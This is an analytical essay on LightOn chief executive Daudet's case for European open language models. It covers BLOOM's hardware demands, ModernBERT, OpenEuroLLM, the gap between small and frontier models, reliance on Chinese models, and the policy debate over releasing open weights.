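In the joint ModernBERT announcement, Warner and colleagues said they released the intermediate checkpoints to support future research and let people adapt the model to their own fields. LightOn's own post from the same day, *ModernBERT* (2024), also encouraged "the community to build on them", but spent more space on the company's customers, who wanted private search on their own infrastructure at a reasonable cost. It ended with an invitation to try Paradigm. The press release did not make a case for openness or quote Daudet.

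The customers' reasons support building a small model that runs on-premises, but they are weaker reasons for releasing it to everyone. LightOn could have installed a proprietary encoder on a bank's servers, and the bank's documents would have been just as safe.

The OCR announcements were more openly commercial. LightOn built the first model into its paid enterprise search. With LightOnOCR-2, LightOn again stressed on-premises use and added that the model would widen Paradigm's lead over the market. Competitors may also download and sell the model, but the claim makes sense if LightOn expects to earn its money from the platform, as it did with Alfred, or from having the next version first.

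## Daudet's arguments for European open models and the limits he saw

Daudet has said fairly little in public about open models under his own name. The main statements are an essay from 2022, an interview that probably dates from 2023, and short quotations in press releases from 2024 and 2025. In 2022 he wanted Europe to buy better machines so that it could run the largest open models, but by 2025 his emphasis had shifted to smaller models, which he argued would serve companies well.

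### The open model that was too big for French clouds

In *Cloud souverain*, Daudet (2022) replied to an essay on European cloud computing by Thomas Reynaud, head of the French telecoms group Iliad. Both essays appeared in the online magazine of Terra Nova, a think tank where Daudet helped lead the working group on higher education and research from 2012 to 2017. He agreed with Reynaud that Europe was becoming more dependent on American and Chinese cloud companies and supported a European cloud backed by a "Buy European Act".

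Daudet wrote that one server is as good as another for most purposes, but large language models needed Nvidia's best GPUs, then the A100 and H100. The United States had just banned their export to China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had offered these GPUs for two years, he wrote, while European providers had none. LightOn therefore ran its customers' models on an American cloud, which he described as extremely efficient.

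His example was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that LightOn's researchers had helped design. He said the French state had paid the equivalent of several million euros to train it on the Jean Zay supercomputer, and that more than 500 researchers had contributed. But the model was too big for French clouds, so it could not "truly benefit the ecosystem".

BLOOM's memory requirements are consistent with his claim. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 352 gigabytes, more than the 320 gigabytes available on a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. With the 80-gigabyte version, the weights alone would fill most of five cards, and a provider would in practice use a full server of eight. Fifteen mid-range cards with 24 gigabytes each could also hold BLOOM, but it would run slowly because the cards would have to pass data to one another for every word the model wrote. Storing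 each parameter in one byte would halve the memory to 176 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but would still require three 80-gigabyte cards. BLOOM was therefore "too big" in the sense that it was too slow or too expensive to run on the machines that French providers rented out.

Daudet thought it made sense for providers in a competitive market to offer only mid-range servers, since these covered most customers' needs. But he thought a cloud that Europe built for its independence needed more powerful hardware, because it would otherwise exclude the most advanced AI. He acknowledged that the extra cost was significant and expected growing demand to cover it, but he gave no figures for either.

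French companies have since closed the gap he described, at least for customers of LightOn's size. In March 2024 Orange Business, the corporate arm of the telecoms company Orange, began renting out powerful GPUs in its French data centres for training and running models. LightOn later trained ModernBERT on that platform. In November 2025 Oreus and LightOn's *OREUS DISTRIBUE L’IA DE LIGHTON SUR SA PLATEFORME SOUVERAINE* (2025) announced a multi-year contract under which Oreus, a French operator, supplies LightOn with latest-generation GPUs. LightOn Suite now runs on the cloud of Scaleway, part of Reynaud's group.

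All this probably came too late to help BLOOM, which newer and much smaller models had overtaken. Europe as a whole is also still short of computing power. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5–6%, compared with roughly 75% for the United States. A French bank can rent enough French-hosted GPUs to run a large open model, but a European lab would struggle to match the training runs of the American leaders, and both would still rely mostly on American chips.

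### Privacy and a predictable bill

In an interview with Orange, Daudet called BLOOM a "magnificent research project" but added that its makers had not designed it for production in companies. The interview is undated but most likely from 2023, because Orange's *Machine learning* page lists it beside an article about AI ethics in 2023 and another that introduces ChatGPT, and Daudet talks about Paradigm as new.

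Daudet gave two reasons to choose LightOn over ChatGPT. Companies using ChatGPT had "no idea" what they would pay at the end of the month, whereas LightOn charged for a software licence. LightOn also installed Paradigm on the customer's own infrastructure, so a bank, insurer or hospital kept control of its data.

The privacy argument holds for on-site installations, but the cost argument is only partly right. A licence fixes the price of the software, but the customer must also buy or rent GPUs and pay for them even when they are idle. That suits an organisation with heavy, steady use. A small firm that asks a few hundred questions a week would probably spend less by paying per use, even if the bill varies.

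As with ModernBERT, neither reason requires LightOn to publish the weights. Other benefits, such as testing by outsiders, do depend on publication. Daudet did not mention them in the interview, but LightOn did in its stock-market filing about a year later.

Daudet described a 40-billion-parameter model as LightOn's "own" and said it was trained on about 500 billion words from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It is unclear which model he meant. Alfred was that size, but LightOn built it on Falcon.

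When Orange Business launched its GPU service, which LightOn covered on its blog on 19 March 2024, Daudet called his company a "strong advocate of open source". The launch also included a version of LightOn's software that Orange hosts and manages for smaller firms. Few small firms want to run GPU servers, so this was a sensible change from the on-site installations he had promoted in the interview, but the hosted version is "sovereign" only in the sense that the host is French.

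### OpenEuroLLM and the turn to smaller models

On 3 February 2025, LightOn (2025) announced that it had joined OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for Europe. "The frantic race for power is no longer the only path to follow," Daudet said. He preferred "more economical but highly effective models" for professional needs and thought a tool's relevance and accessibility mattered more than its raw performance.

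LightOn had already moved in this direction. The default model in Paradigm was by then less than a twentieth of BLOOM's size. According to the announcement, ModernBERT had also been downloaded 4.8 million times in the preceding month, though this figure doesn't show how many people used it. The company sometimes overstated its case. When it released ModernBERT, LightOn (2024) presented the model as a cheap alternative to large language models such as GPT, but customers who want written answers still need a model that can generate text.

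In the same announcement, Daudet called the EU's AI Act "a true catalyst for innovation towards trustworthy AI". He did not explain how the law would have that effect. Perhaps he meant that buyers will trust AI more if every supplier has to document its models, and that this helps suppliers who already work in the open. The Act also has lighter rules for those suppliers. Three and a half months earlier, LightOn had warned investors in a stock-market filing that compliance could raise its costs, take up staff time and restrict the markets it could sell to, and that fines could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Such filings have to list risks, and Carron signed this one, so it does not contradict Daudet. But the paperwork will be a greater burden for a company with about 45 employees than for Google, and Daudet offered no evidence that the benefits would outweigh it.

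OpenEuroLLM runs from 1 February 2025 to January 2028. LightOn's *OpenEuroLLM* page gives its budget as €37.4 million, of which the European Commission pays €20.6 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. The twenty founding partners include the German company Aleph Alpha, universities such as Helsinki, Oslo and Tübingen, and the supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Jülich. Another partner, Finland's Silo AI, belongs to the American chipmaker AMD. If the partners shared the budget equally, each would get about €620,000 a year, enough to employ a handful of researchers.

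OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported in December 2025 that the project had also received more than 10 million GPU hours on four public European supercomputers. This is a generous allocation for a public project. By Daudet's figure, GPT-3 took 3 million hours, on older and slower cards.

The partners promise to publish data, code and weights, which would come closer to the Open Source Initiative's definition than most of LightOn's releases do. So far they have published preparatory work, which OpenEuroLLM (2026) listed in March 2026: a catalogue of training datasets, a large set of machine-generated text for languages that have too little text, and small reference models of about 2 billion parameters, which let researchers compare results between languages. The flagship models for all the official EU languages had not yet been released in December 2025, and there is no sign that they have been since.

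On its page, LightOn calls itself a "key partner" and counts 21 project members, so the page is probably newer than the original announcement. But the page is undated and does not name a model or dataset that LightOn has contributed. LightOn is probably still in the project, but it is hard to tell how much work it does there.

Other European teams have already delivered models of the kind Daudet wanted. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Its developers repeated text in the scarcer languages during training, and alternated between phases that gave every language equal weight and phases that followed the natural mix of languages in the data. At two bytes per parameter, the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte card. The University of Edinburgh helped build EuroLLM-22B, a separate project. Slator reported that the European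 Commission's translation department released a model for all 24 official EU languages in July 2026. The department built it by further training Mixtral, an open-weight model from France's Mistral, which makes it a good example of what Daudet had in mind, a public body adapting a European model for its own work.

Euronext's *LightOn* page advertises another interview with Daudet, from February 2025, about the company's history and the role of AI in business. Since returning to academic work that September, he has spoken publicly about optical computing, but no later interview, hearing or open letter on European open models was found.

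### The argument as a whole

Daudet never set out his case in one place. Put together from these statements, it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments will use language models for much of their work with text, including confidential text.
2. If they can only reach these models through a foreign provider's cloud, that provider controls their access, their costs and the security of their data.
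3. An organisation that has a model's weights and suitable machines can run the model itself.
4. Economical models are good enough for most professional tasks, so many organisations can afford to do this.
5. Europe has the people and resources to build such models if its leaders coordinate.

Therefore, Europe should build open models and the computing infrastructure to run them.

Daudet emphasised computing more in 2022 and economical models more in 2025. The two priorities are broadly compatible, since a smaller model also needs fewer of the scarce GPUs. The weakest part of his argument is the concluding demand for *European* models. An organisation can run an open-weight model itself wherever the model was made, so a company that only wants privacy could download an American or Chinese one.

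### Chinese models in place of American ones

Many companies do that. Le Picard (2025), writing in April for the French Institute of International Relations, described American technology giants as dominant along the whole chain of generative AI, including open source. In a later submission, the Centre for Future Generations described a different market, in which DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen lead among open-weight models and the best American systems are closed. It warned that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". LightOn itself uses a component from Qwen3 to generate text in its document reader.

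Daudet's best reply is that depending on OpenAI differs from depending on Alibaba. OpenAI can raise its prices, withdraw a model or receive a court order for a customer's data. None of these risks applies to a copy of Alibaba's Qwen on a French server. If relations with China broke down, the customer would have time to find a replacement.

This addresses the worry about being cut off. But Europe would still have to wait for Alibaba to release the next version, as LightOn waited for the makers of Falcon and Llama, and a Chinese model may have a political slant or hidden faults that are hard to find without its training data. Slant matters a great deal in a chatbot that answers citizens' questions, but much less in a program that copies the text of an invoice, where a customer can compare the output with the page.

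So the case for open weights survives the objection, which also strengthens the case for European ones. The difficulty is paying for them. The think tank estimates that Mistral's models are six to twelve months behind the leaders and cost more per token. It proposes directing some of the EU's €2 trillion a year in public purchasing to European developers, without forcing anyone to buy an inferior model. This is a milder version of the "Buy European Act" that Daudet supported in 2022.

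### Whether small models are enough

Closed models keep improving, and open models trail them by a few months. Baba Aissa (2026), in *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie*, reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months in September 2026. The Centre for Future Generations cites an earlier estimate of about three months from the research group Epoch AI. The two figures may rest on different methods, so they don't show that the gap is growing.

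A delay in months can also mislead, because the difference in ability is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If the best closed model gains 2 points a month on some test, an open model 4.4 months behind is about 9 points worse. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the same delay means about 18 points. These estimates also compare the best closed models with the best open ones, which are mostly large and Chinese. An economical European model that fits on one or two cards will be further behind.

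Daudet could answer that many tasks only need a model to be good enough. If a model reads scanned contracts accurately enough for a company's purposes, it will still do so after a rival releases a more capable one. LightOnOCR-2 beat much larger models at this kind of work. The Centre for Future Generations agrees that lightweight open models suit such work, and thinks they could help smaller European firms, only 17% of which use AI.

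The answer does not hold for competitive work. A bank's security team needs tools as good as its attackers', and a software company coding with last year's model may lose to one using this year's. The think tank expects closed models to remain better for many applications. LightOn has in effect accepted this by letting Paradigm customers connect a proprietary model while keeping LightOn's search tools.

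Daudet's claim is therefore right for the products LightOn sells, most of which find, read or summarise documents. It would be too modest as a plan for the whole of Europe. But he said only that there were paths other than the race for power, and in 2022 he had wanted European clouds to be able to run the most powerful AI available.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a model through an API can block a criminal's account or quickly correct a dangerous fault, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users can remove a model's safety training with little skill or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models altered in this way. Licences such as BLOOM's, which forbids a list of harmful uses, don't help much because nobody can see what people do with a copy on their own machine.

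This dispute continues. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026), the AI pioneer Yann LeCun accused Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of open models to keep control of the industry. Amodei had written in July that he did not want to ban open weights but thought the most powerful systems should have to pass safety checks.

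No statement by Daudet was found on whether some models are too dangerous to publish. In the 2022 essay he mentioned that large models could combine personal information from many sources, and that they mattered for defence and intelligence, but he treated both as reasons for Europe to have its own infrastructure. LightOn's filing deals with misuse mainly as a business risk, because the company's reputation could suffer if customers broke the law with its products.

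The objection has no complete answer, because nobody can take back a downloaded model. This lets a hospital rely on it, but it also lets a fraudster keep using it. The best defence of open weights is to compare what a release makes possible with what people could already do. By that standard, LightOn's models are of little concern. ModernBERT can't write text. LightOnOCR transcribes pages, which might help a thief sort through stolen files, but so would many other programs. Alfred could have written spam or propaganda in 2023, but so could Falcon, which was already public.

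But risk also depends on what a model generates. RITA, LightOn's family of protein models, is small too, but it generates biological sequences, and experts worry more about misuse of those than of chatbots. RITA is old and was trained on a public database, so it probably adds little danger now. A much better successor would deserve a check by biosecurity specialists before anyone released its weights.

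The Centre for Future Generations recommends rules of this kind, which would place few restrictions on weaker models and require stronger evidence of safety for more capable ones. Almost everything LightOn has published would fall into the lightest category, so the worry applies more to the policy Daudet supported than to his company's models. If OpenEuroLLM or a successor produces a model that rivals the best closed ones, Europe will have to decide whether to publish the weights, and Daudet's statements offer no guidance on that.
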